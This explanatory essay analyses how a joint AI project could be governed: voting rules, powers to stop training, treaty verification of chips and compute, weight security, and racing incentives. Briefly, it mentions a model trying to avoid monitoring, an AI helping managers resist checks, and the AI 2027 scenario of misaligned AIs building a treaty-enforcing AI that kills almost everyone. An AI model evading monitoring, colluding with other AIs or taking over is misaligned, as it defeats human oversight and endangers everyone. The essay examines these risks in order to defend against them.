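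Chernobyl provides some evidence that outsiders can help. After the accident, western analysts using data released by Soviet scientists were apparently the first to suggest publicly that the shutdown rods had increased the reactor's power. The IAEA's advisers thought a competent independent review would surely have found the design faults before the accident. But Soviet organisations were bad at passing warnings to each other. Chernobyl's staff didn't know the real causes of a 1975 accident at a similar reactor in Leningrad. In a joint project, a warning might have to cross several organisations and languages before it reached someone who could act on it.

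### How many members should have to agree

A project with several members needs a rule for turning their separate judgments into a decision. Take five members who each have a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous launch for a safe one, and the same chance of mistaking a safe launch for a dangerous one. "Launch" here can mean starting a training run as well as releasing a model. If their errors are independent, the results are:

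| Votes needed to launch | Chance of making a dangerous launch | Chance of blocking a safe launch | Chance of making at least one of 100 dangerous launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 0.001% | Almost 100% |
| Two | 8.1% | 0.05% | Almost 100% |
| Three | 0.9% | 0.9% | 58% |
| Four | 0.05% | 8.1% | 4.5% |
| Five | 0.001% | 41% | 0.1% |

A majority vote looks safe for a single decision but not for a hundred. Unanimity is much safer, but it blocks about two in five safe launches. If dangerous and safe launches come up equally often, unanimity is worth it when a wrong launch is more than about 47 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If only one launch in a hundred is dangerous, a wrong launch has to be more than about 4,600 times as bad. If a wrong launch would kill everyone and a refusal would mean a delay of only a few months, unanimity would easily be justified in either case.

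The tiny figures for unanimity depend on the members making independent errors, which is unlikely. If all five share a blind spot that covers 1% of dangerous launches, unanimity lets through about 1% of them instead of 0.001%, and the chance of at least one bad launch in a hundred goes back up to about 63%.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies groups in which any one member can act for the whole group. Even if every member is unbiased and wants what is best for everyone, such a group acts too often, because the member who most overestimates the value of acting makes the decision.

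In their model, an initiative has a true value V, which is negative if it would do harm. Each of N agents estimates V with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is below x. An agent holds back from a harmful initiative with probability F(−V), so the chance that at least one agent goes ahead is 1 − F(−V)^N. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and V is −1, a lone agent goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 29% with two agents, about 50% with four and 58% with five.

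One of their examples is the design of the hydrogen bomb. Probably only four governments knew it until the late 1970s, and all kept it secret. Then the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than publication would. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim to know whether the magazine was right. Thomas Austin made a clearer mistake when he released rabbits in Australia in 1859. He thought a few could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

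If five AI developers worked separately, the most optimistic one would decide when the world got superintelligence, even if none of them cared about winning. Merging would therefore make the world safer, a benefit that the race models leave out. A consortium would lose this benefit if it gave every member a copy of a powerful base model, because any member could ignore a vote and use its copy.

If a ban left only one developer, that would avoid the curse too. Bostrom and colleagues showed that a group does much better even if it lets its tallest member decide. A majority vote does better still, because it also evens out individual errors. So the curse is a strong argument against having many independent developers, but only a modest one for sharing control among several members.

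Agents can also correct for the curse on their own. If the values of possible initiatives average zero and vary as much as the agents' errors in estimating them, each of two agents should act only when its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only when it is above about 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* also disputes that the curse affects all agents. But to make this correction, developers must distrust their own optimism and know roughly how many others could act, and commercial pressure makes it harder to hold back.

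Another objection is that acting alone has often turned out well. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most people with access presumably wouldn't have. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons.

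For a joint project, the objection is a good reason to let individuals raise the alarm without asking permission, but not to let them launch the system. A leak like Ellsberg's could be very valuable if managers were hiding a danger. But it might also reveal how to build something dangerous, so staff need someone outside management who can hear secret warnings and act on them.

### The price of a veto

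The curse also works in reverse. When every member has to agree, the most pessimistic one decides, so a group of honest people will reject too many good ideas. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block most resolutions. Some vetoes probably protect a country's interests, and others may reflect a sincere view of the common good. The United States said it vetoed a 2011 resolution on Israeli settlements because the resolution would impede peace talks. Outsiders can't easily tell which kind of veto they are seeing, and the members of an AI project would have the same difficulty with each other's vetoes.

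A member with a veto could use it to bargain, blocking a safe training run until the others gave it more computing power or a bigger share of the profits. Worse, it could sell its consent to a dangerous run. A project could make both harder by asking members to submit safety objections in writing to a technical panel, and by negotiating money and access separately.

A member that keeps losing arguments might also leave and build alone. In the table, unanimity lets through 0.001% of dangerous launches and majority rule lets through 0.9%. But if just one in a hundred refusals led a member to leave and make the dangerous launch itself, unanimity would do slightly worse than majority rule with no departures. The most optimistic member would be the most likely to leave, so its departure would bring back the unilateralist's curse. Strict vetoes are therefore safest when the ban covers former members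 and nobody can take the weights away.

Whether deadlock is dangerous depends on what happens while the members disagree. Suppose a training run already under way turns out to be dangerous, and each of the five members independently has a 90% chance of recognising this. If the run continues until all five vote to stop it, there is a 41% chance that it continues. If it stops unless all five vote to continue, the chance is 0.001%. A proposal that promises every member a veto should therefore specify whether members can veto going ahead or stopping. It is safer for permission to expire at short intervals, so that the project stops if the members can't agree to renew it.

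### When nobody feels responsible

When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and the decision to launch Challenger is a good example. Hardy said he would follow Thiokol's recommendation, and Thiokol changed its recommendation after Hardy and Mulloy criticised it, so each organisation could believe that the other had judged the launch safe. Stanley Reinartz, a NASA manager, knew of the engineers' concerns and chose not to pass them up to the shuttle's programme manager, although a colleague thought he should. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that everybody had known about the problem with the seals, but the Commission found that senior managers hadn't.

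William Rogers, who chaired the Commission, complained that many of those involved had voted "maybe" or not voted at all. He suggested that the process should require people to take stands and keep a record of them (*NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, Los Angeles Times).

Chernobyl's chief engineer approved the test, and the regulations didn't require him to ask the reactor's designers or the regulator. According to the Soviet record in the National Security Archive, the plant's director took no part in preparing or running the test. Experts described the safety section of the test plan as "purely formal" in a Soviet document that the IAEA circulated in 1986. The section required staff to get the shift foreman's permission for switching operations and to follow the plant's usual instructions in an emergency.

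The voting rule affects how responsible members feel. With a majority vote, a member who approves a bad launch can say it would have happened anyway. If the vote must be unanimous, nobody has that excuse, because every approval is necessary. Members may still leave the careful reading to one another, so each should have to record what it checked, what it didn't check and what evidence would have changed its vote.

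### Does sharing control make it easier to stop?

There is a good argument that merging makes it easier to stop. A company that stops in the middle of a race may not prevent the disaster, because a rival can run the same dangerous experiment a month later. In a merger, one decision stops everybody, so no member falls behind another. Members can also be more honest about bad news, because a frightening test result doesn't give a competitor an advantage.

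The benefit depends on members trusting that everyone has stopped, and on who bears the costs of stopping. A company that borrowed heavily to build the data centres may be desperate to continue while a government partner is happy to wait. Separate companies can also stop, as some did when they paused work in 2026 despite the competition.

Forethought asks what would stop a merged project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had huge amounts of power. Companies under competitive pressure have commercial reasons to keep some of their good behaviour, whereas a monopoly's internal checks are a matter of policy and are easier to reverse. Members could stop the project only if they controlled something it needed, such as its electricity or chips, or could shut down its data centres themselves. Even that might not be enough if the project already had an AI system that could help its managers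 resist.

Shared control removes one of the strongest reasons not to stop, and it lets partners refuse to continue. It is less useful if the partners all want the same results by the same date. In that case, a lone developer with an independent regulator might be easier to stop than a coalition whose members only supervise one another.

### Make the power to stop real

Members should agree on thresholds for stopping before they know which experiment will cross them. A threshold might be a dangerous ability in a test, a theft of the weights or an unexplained attempt by a model to avoid monitoring. Agreeing to stop at some future result is much easier than giving up a promising project that has just produced it. Before the Chernobyl accident, no rule prevented the operators from running the reactor at 200 megawatts, although the test plan specified 700. Afterward, Soviet engineers made 700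 megawatts the minimum for steady operation of that type of reactor.

A threshold also has to be easy to measure in time to act on it. Chernobyl's operators were supposed to shut the reactor down if the reactivity margin, a measure of how much control the rods still provided, fell to the equivalent of 15 rods. Later calculations put it at eight just before the test. But the equipment that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. The operators thought the limit was there to keep power evenly spread through the reactor, and didn't know that breaking it could make an accident much worse. An AI project should explain what each limit is for, and avoid limits that depend on tests that won't give results until the training run is over.

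The power to halt work should belong to a body with its own staff, money and access to the systems. The IAEA's advisers wanted nuclear regulators to be independent, with government backing and powers of enforcement, because plants will always be under pressure to meet production goals. The AI project's managers shouldn't control the promotions of the people who run this body. Those people should also report directly to every member of the coalition, so that no manager can keep a warning from any of them.

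Such a body could combine the advantages of the voting rules. Any one of its five members could halt a launch for 30 days, once per proposal, and two objections could block it until new evidence appeared. With the error rates in the table, the project would delay about 41% of safe launches by a month but keep blocking only about 8%. It would go ahead with 0.05% of dangerous ones. This seems a reasonable compromise for most decisions, though the members might still prefer to require unanimous approval for an irreversible step.

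The burden of proof should stay with whoever wants to go ahead. The night before Challenger's launch, somebody asked Boisjoly to quantify his concerns, but he didn't have the data to do it. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved the seals would fail, since five of them didn't. A strict version of this rule might prevent anyone from ever building a superintelligence, because it may be impossible to prove that one is safe. The members therefore shouldn't vote on a launch until they have agreed on how much remaining risk they would accept and what evidence would count.

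The project also has to know that its method of stopping works. When Chernobyl's operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods needed 18 seconds to go in fully, and their first movement probably helped to destroy the reactor. A joint project should practise halting its AI agents at every site, without warning the staff, and measure how long it takes. It should do this with systems weak enough that failing to stop them would be harmless.

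Over time, a power to stop can become nominal without anybody abolishing it. An assessor should look for these signs:

- Managers have waived the same limit several times in a row, or the person who grants the waivers is also responsible for the schedule.
- Staff raised objections that never appeared in the papers for the governing board.
- The body has stopped work for routine problems, as NASA did for crosswinds, but never for a danger that would have meant a long and expensive delay.
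- Rejected proposals pass on a later attempt without any new evidence.
- The safety section of a plan would fit almost any other experiment equally well.
- People who want to stop have to prove that a disaster will happen.

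## Check outsiders and guard against theft

A joint project can safely stop only if nobody else is about to finish. If its members suspect that an outsider is secretly training a similar model, they are in a race again, and stopping starts to look reckless. They also have to watch one another, because a member could secretly run a separate project of its own.

A head start wouldn't last long. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. To prevent this, the researchers, who work at MIRI, drafted a treaty that would stop everyone from building superintelligence,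 perhaps for decades. A joint project would need an exemption, but any ban strong enough to give it that much time would need checks similar to the treaty's.

A national project might try to manage without international cooperation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States can keep its lead through strict export controls on chips and very strong security for its model weights. That would help only while the controls and the security both held, and it would not help a project that wants China as a member.

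### Find the chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. NVIDIA designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors inside them, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a registered building, but they would also have to cover China's growing chip industry.

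Chips that are already in use are harder to find. Governments could order owners to register them, compare the register with sales records, and pay people to hand chips over. Smuggled chips would be missing from much of this paperwork. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Scher and colleagues use the H100, an NVIDIA chip, as a unit of computing power.

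Their draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a registered building. All these limits are best guesses, and the smaller the group of chips, the harder it is to find:

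| H100s in one place | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Most useful ways for other countries to find them | Deadline for registering them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Satellite images, power use, sales records, inspections, whistleblowers | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | The same, plus watching the black market | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers, watching the black market | Day 10 |
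| 100 | 117 days | The same as for 1,000 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Sales records, whistleblowers, watching the black market | Year 2 |

A search could find nearly all the missing chips and still leave enough for a secret project. If a million chips are missing and investigators find 99% of them, the other 10,000 could complete a forbidden training run in a little over a day.

Large data centres are the easiest to find. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, plus more for cooling. That takes large power lines and substations, and the waste heat shows up on thermal images. A government could hide a data centre inside an aluminium smelter, which uses a similar amount of power, but inspectors could visit the smelters. It could also bury the power lines, but satellites would probably see the digging.

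Satellites become unreliable for finding sites with around 1,000 chips. Scher and colleagues expect that even a country's own police may have trouble finding sites with fewer than 100. A cheat could also spread chips among many small sites and train one model across all of them. This is difficult with current methods, and the draft bans research that would make it easier. Registering the largest sites first protects most of the world's computing power quickly, but it gives owners of smaller sites time to hide them.

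### Check what the chips are doing

The same chips can run an existing chatbot or train its successor, so inspectors also need to know how owners use them. With the methods of 2025, chips must exchange far more data during training than when they run a finished model. Inspectors could therefore connect them with cables too slow for training. They could also measure the power each building uses, or repeat a sample of the work its owner reported and compare the results.

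Under the draft, anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Further training of older models could use at most 10²³ FLOP. This lower limit is necessary because developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of these models.

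A developer could hide a small forbidden run inside a large permitted operation. If sensors can measure a data centre's activity only to within 1%, a developer running 100,000 chips there could hide the work of 1,000, which is enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days.

The other gap is that finished models can help to invent better training methods, which brings superintelligence closer without any training run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this was a minor problem because existing models didn't seem capable enough to contribute much. Now that AI systems do a growing share of AI development, inspectors would have to tell whether a model was helping with ordinary software or with research into its own successor, which slow cables don't make any easier.

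### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of capability fall to a third every year. If this continued, a fixed limit would soon stop protecting anyone. The following table shows what would happen to a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the day the treaty begins:

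| Years later | FLOP needed for an equally capable model | Time needed with 16 unregistered H100s | Largest unregistered group that gives the original protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 16 chips |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 5 chips |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 1 chip |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | Less than 1 chip |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days | Less than 1 chip |

After a little more than four years, the run would fall below 10²² FLOP, so nobody would have to report it. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but within three years they would have to inspect individual chips, and eventually home computers.

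This is why the draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips and new ways to make them. It doesn't restrict narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. The restrictions would have to work extremely well. To keep a limit from weakening by more than a factor of ten over twenty years, they would have to hold improvements in algorithms to about 12% a year. One big discovery could account for most of that factor of ten. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

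Research is the hardest thing to check because people can develop ideas without a dedicated facility. It helps that few people work at the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview them, watch for several leaving their jobs at once, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum.

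These methods might expose a secret laboratory with hundreds of employees, but they would probably miss a handful of people working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty might not survive if such an approach succeeded.

A joint project would make the problem worse in a way that a complete halt would not, because its researchers would keep finding better algorithms. Each one that leaked would reduce the number of chips an outsider needs. The project therefore has to protect its methods as carefully as its weights, or leaks will gradually undermine the ban that gives it time.

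### Who inspects and who enforces

The draft puts in charge an Executive Council made up, at first, of the United States and China. The Council acts only when both agree, and either can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. In an emergency, the head of that body can tighten a limit at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

Any country in the treaty could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site anywhere in the world. Once the Council called for one, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. A country could face up to 20 of these inspections a year. But the Council would need the votes of both the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory.

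Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting both powers run their own checks. The technical body would share all its information with them, and every country would promise not to interfere with the others' satellites. Using a veto would also raise suspicion. But the arrangement is still much stricter with a small country than with either of the two countries most able to cheat.

Enforcement has the same weakness. Countries would begin with sanctions and diplomatic pressure. If these failed, they could sabotage a forbidden project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or destroy its large groups of chips. These threats might deter a small country, but a threat to bomb a data centre in China or the United States is less believable,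 since both have nuclear weapons.

An exemption for a joint project could weaken support for the whole system, because countries outside the project would have to accept that its members could do what outsiders might be bombed for doing. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions, along with a field of alignment research that has been solving problems for years. Supporters of a joint project often want to start the project first and use it to create that field.

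### What is ready and what needs years

Technical reviews agree that governments could verify an AI treaty eventually, but much of the equipment doesn't exist yet. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describe six methods. Three of them depend on people and three on technology:

| Method | Main advantage | Readiness |
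|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence (three methods) | Need little new technology | Available soonest, but may fail against a small, loyal group |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Can be added to existing chips | Need development and testing; the strongest versions need new hardware around the chip |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Can be added to existing chips | Need new sensors, trusted computers to analyse the results, and answers to unsolved technical problems |
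| Security features inside the chips | Give the most complete view of what a chip does | Serious unsolved problems; owners might have to replace insecure chips |

If each of the six methods had an independent 50% chance of catching a cheat, together they would catch 98% of cheats. The three that rely on people would alone catch 88%, and fewer if whatever kept employees from reporting a violation also helped them lie in interviews.

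Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated in 2024 that it would take two to five years to develop chip security features that could withstand a government trying to cheat without getting caught, and only months to develop cruder versions. Scher and colleagues, who cite this estimate, saw no significant progress more than a year later, so they still expect two to five years. Fitting the features to existing chips might take another year or two, while replacing the chips instead might take four, for a total of three to nine years. In the meantime, inspectors would have to stay in the data centres or make sure that the chips were switched off.

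The two plans also differ in scale. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to keep governments from intruding on ordinary computer users and partly because small violations are hard to distinguish from measurement errors. The MIRI draft covers even groups of just over 16 chips, so the six methods might not be enough to enforce it, even if they all worked as Baker and colleagues hope.

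The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has focused on whether rivals could check each other without revealing their secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible treaties under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics. *AI Verification* (Harack, April 2026) argues that new tools, once built, could make rules on AI credible without exposing what governments and companies want to hide.

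Someone also has to test these verification methods by trying to defeat them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) listed this testing as future work, and Baker and colleagues were still calling for it a year later. Before the members of a joint project rely on any method, they should hire experts to try to hide a forbidden training run from it.

### The plan of 1946

Governments considered a joint project for a dangerous technology once before. In March 1946 the United States government published the Acheson–Lilienthal report on controlling atomic energy. A group of advisers, including Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote most of it. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could still operate safer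 facilities under licence.

The advisers had first considered inspections and concluded that inspections alone would fail. Most steps towards nuclear power are also steps towards a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a country intended to do with a legal plant. They would need to know as much as the people they were checking, and few good scientists would want to spend their careers as police. Countries would also remain rivals, each worrying about how quickly the others could switch to making weapons.

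International ownership was meant to solve all three problems. An authority that did its own research would attract good scientists and keep up with new discoveries. No country would be allowed a dangerous plant of its own, so inspectors who found one would know it was a violation without having to work out what it was for.

The argument applies quite well to AI. The same chips have safe and dangerous uses, and the people most able to recognise a forbidden experiment mostly work for the companies that inspectors would need to check. A joint project could employ these people. It could also make violations easier to recognise, because nobody else would be allowed to do a large training run. But a ban can also make violations easier to recognise, without common ownership. The MIRI draft treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its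 owner says.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added that violators must always be punished and that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first and set up controls afterward. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto or let a foreign authority run its industry. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

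Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, and historians disagree about whether a more generous offer could have succeeded. The failure therefore doesn't prove that international ownership can't work, but it does show how hard it is for the side that is ahead to persuade its rival to submit to inspection first. A western AI project that invited China to stop and join later would have the same problem. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by applying the same limits to both powers at once and giving each a veto, but a veto would also let a violator block its own punishment, which Baruch wanted to prevent.

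The world settled for inspections without international ownership. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, has 191 parties, and inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. The treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea joined and then left. The advisers of 1946 were too pessimistic if the aim was to have few nuclear powers, but a system with four failures would be inadequate for superintelligence if a single secret one would be a catastrophe.

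### One large target or several small ones

Inspections can make theft easier. Under the MIRI draft, developers of medium-sized models must show inspectors all their code and data, and give the technical body copies of the model on request. The draft requires this body to pass everything it learns to the US and Chinese governments, but it also says that countries won't get access to models they didn't train. A real treaty would have to settle which rule takes precedence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as a system that proves one side is obeying the rules while both sides keep their most important secrets.

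A merger could raise or lower the risk of theft, according to Hadshar and Davidson's 2024 note for Forethought. One project has fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to protect. It can spend more on security than any of its members could alone, and it would probably get the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it with greater effort and sooner, which would leave it less time to prepare. It might also have more employees and buildings than the separate companies combined.

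If three companies with equally good models each had an independent 20% chance of having their weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 49%. A merged project would be safer if its own risk were 30%, but not if stronger attacks raised it to 60%. Hadshar and Davidson think that a single project would be harder to steal from but that thieves would have more reason to try, and they don't know which effect is larger. They expect merging to do more to stop weaker thieves than China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive. They also think the American government could protect several companies instead, or force them to protect themselves.

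A project can partly choose how many people have access to the weights, and giving fewer people access lowers the risk of theft. If each employee with access has a one in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights, the chance of a theft is 39% when all 5,000 technical staff of the leading companies have access and 1.5% when 150 people do. A small core team may be realistic, since one executive whom Scher and colleagues quote would trust fewer than 150 people in the world to develop a frontier model with a giant computing budget.

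### Klaus Fuchs and the other spies

Hadshar and Davidson wrote about a Western project under one government. A project with several governments also has to trust each member's judgment about its own staff. The most famous failure of that trust happened at Los Alamos.

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. He joined Britain's atomic bomb project in 1941 and soon began passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. British security officers had received reports about his politics but cleared him anyway. He went to the United States with a group of British scientists at the end of 1943 and reached Los Alamos in August 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, accepted Britain's assurance that it had checked its people. In 1945 Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and he didn't confess until 1950.

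If the Americans had refused to work with Britain, Fuchs would never have seen Los Alamos. But the Soviet Union had other sources there. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, offered his help to Soviet agents in 1944. David Greenglass, an army machinist, sketched parts of the bomb. In 2019 historians identified another spy, the engineer Oscar Seborer. George Koval, who was born in Iowa and trained by Soviet military intelligence, worked at other Manhattan Project sites.

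Britain sent about two dozen people to Los Alamos, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, was a spy. There were three known spies among several thousand Americans. These numbers don't show that the foreign partner was far more dangerous, because one case is too few to estimate a rate and most of the Americans knew much less about the bomb than a senior physicist did. Fuchs was probably the most valuable of the spies because of what he knew. Excluding Britain would have reduced the damage from spying but not prevented it, and the project would have lost some excellent scientists. A joint AI project could keep more of the benefit of foreign partners by checking every member's staff to the same standard, instead of relying on each partner to vouch for its own.

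International membership might also remove one motive for spying. Hall later said he had worried about what would happen if the United States alone had the bomb. An AI researcher might likewise leak a model to prevent one country from dominating the rest. Researchers whose own countries already shared control would have less reason to do this, though people from excluded countries might have more.

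### Members who take the work home

A member with legal access to the weights could copy them, leave the project and continue alone, starting from everybody's combined work. The project can make this difficult by keeping the weights at one site and letting members use the model only through a restricted connection. Copying a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take more than eleven days at one megabyte per second. Ordinary text answers need far less bandwidth, so the limit would hardly affect honest users.

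The country that hosts the site could still seize it. To address this risk, the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed spreading dangerous nuclear plants among many countries, so that no country could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory. But copying the weights to every member's country would bring back the weakest-link problem. Scher and colleagues suggest putting important data centres in third countries, or giving the United States and China switches that could permanently shut down each other's chips. Baker and colleagues warn that such controls could be abused and recommend that several parties approve their use.

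Methods are harder to contain than weights because people can remember them. A 1946 American law cut Britain off from nuclear secrets, but William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, then led the construction of a British bomb, tested in 1952. Researchers who went home from an AI project would likewise remember its methods.

Members may also hold back their best ideas. In early 1943 the United States restricted what it told Britain about the atomic bomb, partly because it suspected that the British wanted to use the information in industry after the war. Roosevelt and Churchill restored cooperation that August. An AI company that has a secret project, or expects to compete again later, has the same reason to withhold its best training method and contribute its second-best.

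The other members could test whether a company had shared all its methods by asking it to retrain one of its existing models, on a smaller scale, using only those it had shared. If the result was worse than the original or needed much more computing, something would be missing. The test couldn't reveal a discovery that the company had never used in a model its partners knew about.

### An AI that enforces the treaty

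Checking millions of chips and thousands of researchers is a huge job, and governments may want to give it to AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast, shows how this could go wrong. In the ending where the race continues, the most advanced American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty and design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Both AIs are misaligned, and they build Consensus-1 to serve their own goals. Each government believes that Consensus-1 will hold the other to the treaty, and both countries gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1, which later kills almost everyone.

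This story provides no evidence of how likely such a deal is, but its warning is useful for a joint project. Two rivals who inspect each other separately have two chances to notice a problem. If they leave both inspections to an AI they built together, they can lose both chances at once, and the treaty may forbid them to run anything that could check that AI.

A joint project could use AI for verification with less risk if each member kept its own inspectors and instruments, and could switch off the shared system without anyone's permission. The instruments should be simple enough for the members' engineers to understand completely, such as power meters and cameras. An assessor should ask which checks would still work if the AI running the others were lying.

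## Make an agreement between competing companies lawful and binding

Inspectors can detect when a company breaks an agreement to slow down, but they can't give it a reason to comply. A company that slows down alone loses customers, revenue and staff, while everyone benefits from the extra safety. Developers that would all prefer a slower pace may therefore keep racing.

### What a company gains by breaking a pact

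Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The points in this table are invented, and A's come first in each cell.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| A races | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

Both companies would rather slow down together than race each other. But if B slows down, A gets 10 by racing and 8 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 2 by slowing down. Whatever B does, A gets two more points by racing. The same is true of B, so they both race and get 4 each. Promising to slow down doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

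A penalty can change this if it takes more than two points, on average, from a company that cheats. The size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught must therefore be more than 2. If inspectors catch every violation, a penalty of just over 2 is enough. If they catch half, it must be more than 4, and if they catch one in ten, more than 20.

Reliable inspection helps even when nobody can impose a penalty, because B can start racing again once it learns that A has cheated. Suppose the companies earn these points every month for a year. If A cheats from the start, it gets 10 a month until B finds out and 4 a month after that. Keeping the agreement earns A 8 a month, so cheating pays off only if B takes more than eight months to notice. But A can wait and cheat near the end, when B will notice too late to respond. A company that expects to finish a superintelligence before anyone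 catches it has little to lose if the pact collapses.

If fear of superintelligence lowers the value of racing alone from 10 points to 7, the companies face a trust dilemma like the one Katzke and Futerman described, and A should slow down if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will. Inspection could solve this version of the problem without any penalty, but this gets harder with more companies. If A has four rivals and each has an independent 90% chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that all four keep it is 66%. If a single cheat would leave A with 2 points, that is slightly below the two-thirds A needs to justify slowing down.

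Real companies also aren't equally far along. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which one racer can be ahead. In one of its four outcomes, the racer in front pauses while the one behind sprints to catch up. In the model, this ends if the racer behind comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not if its supply of chips is cut. A bigger prize for the winner also leaves less room for any agreement, so leaders who say that whoever wins AI wins everything make a pact harder to reach.

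### Promises that a company can take back

Two companies tried to deal with racing by making promises on their own. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it worried that the late stages of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

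There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever used the clause. It came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when its directors had just dismissed Altman and, according to press reports, asked Amodei about merging with Anthropic. He declined. It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the clause. In its November 2026 proposal, OpenAI doesn't mention the clause and says that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while they agree on standards.

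The clause would be hard to apply even if OpenAI meant to honour it. OpenAI itself would have to judge which rivals cared enough about safety and how close they were to building AGI, just when AGI seemed most valuable. In a close race, several companies might have a better-than-even chance of succeeding, and each could argue that the others should assist it. An agreement with a competitor to stop competing would also draw antitrust scrutiny.

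In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic made a simpler promise to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In the table's terms, Anthropic had promised to accept 2 points whenever a rival raced, and the new policy lets it race too.

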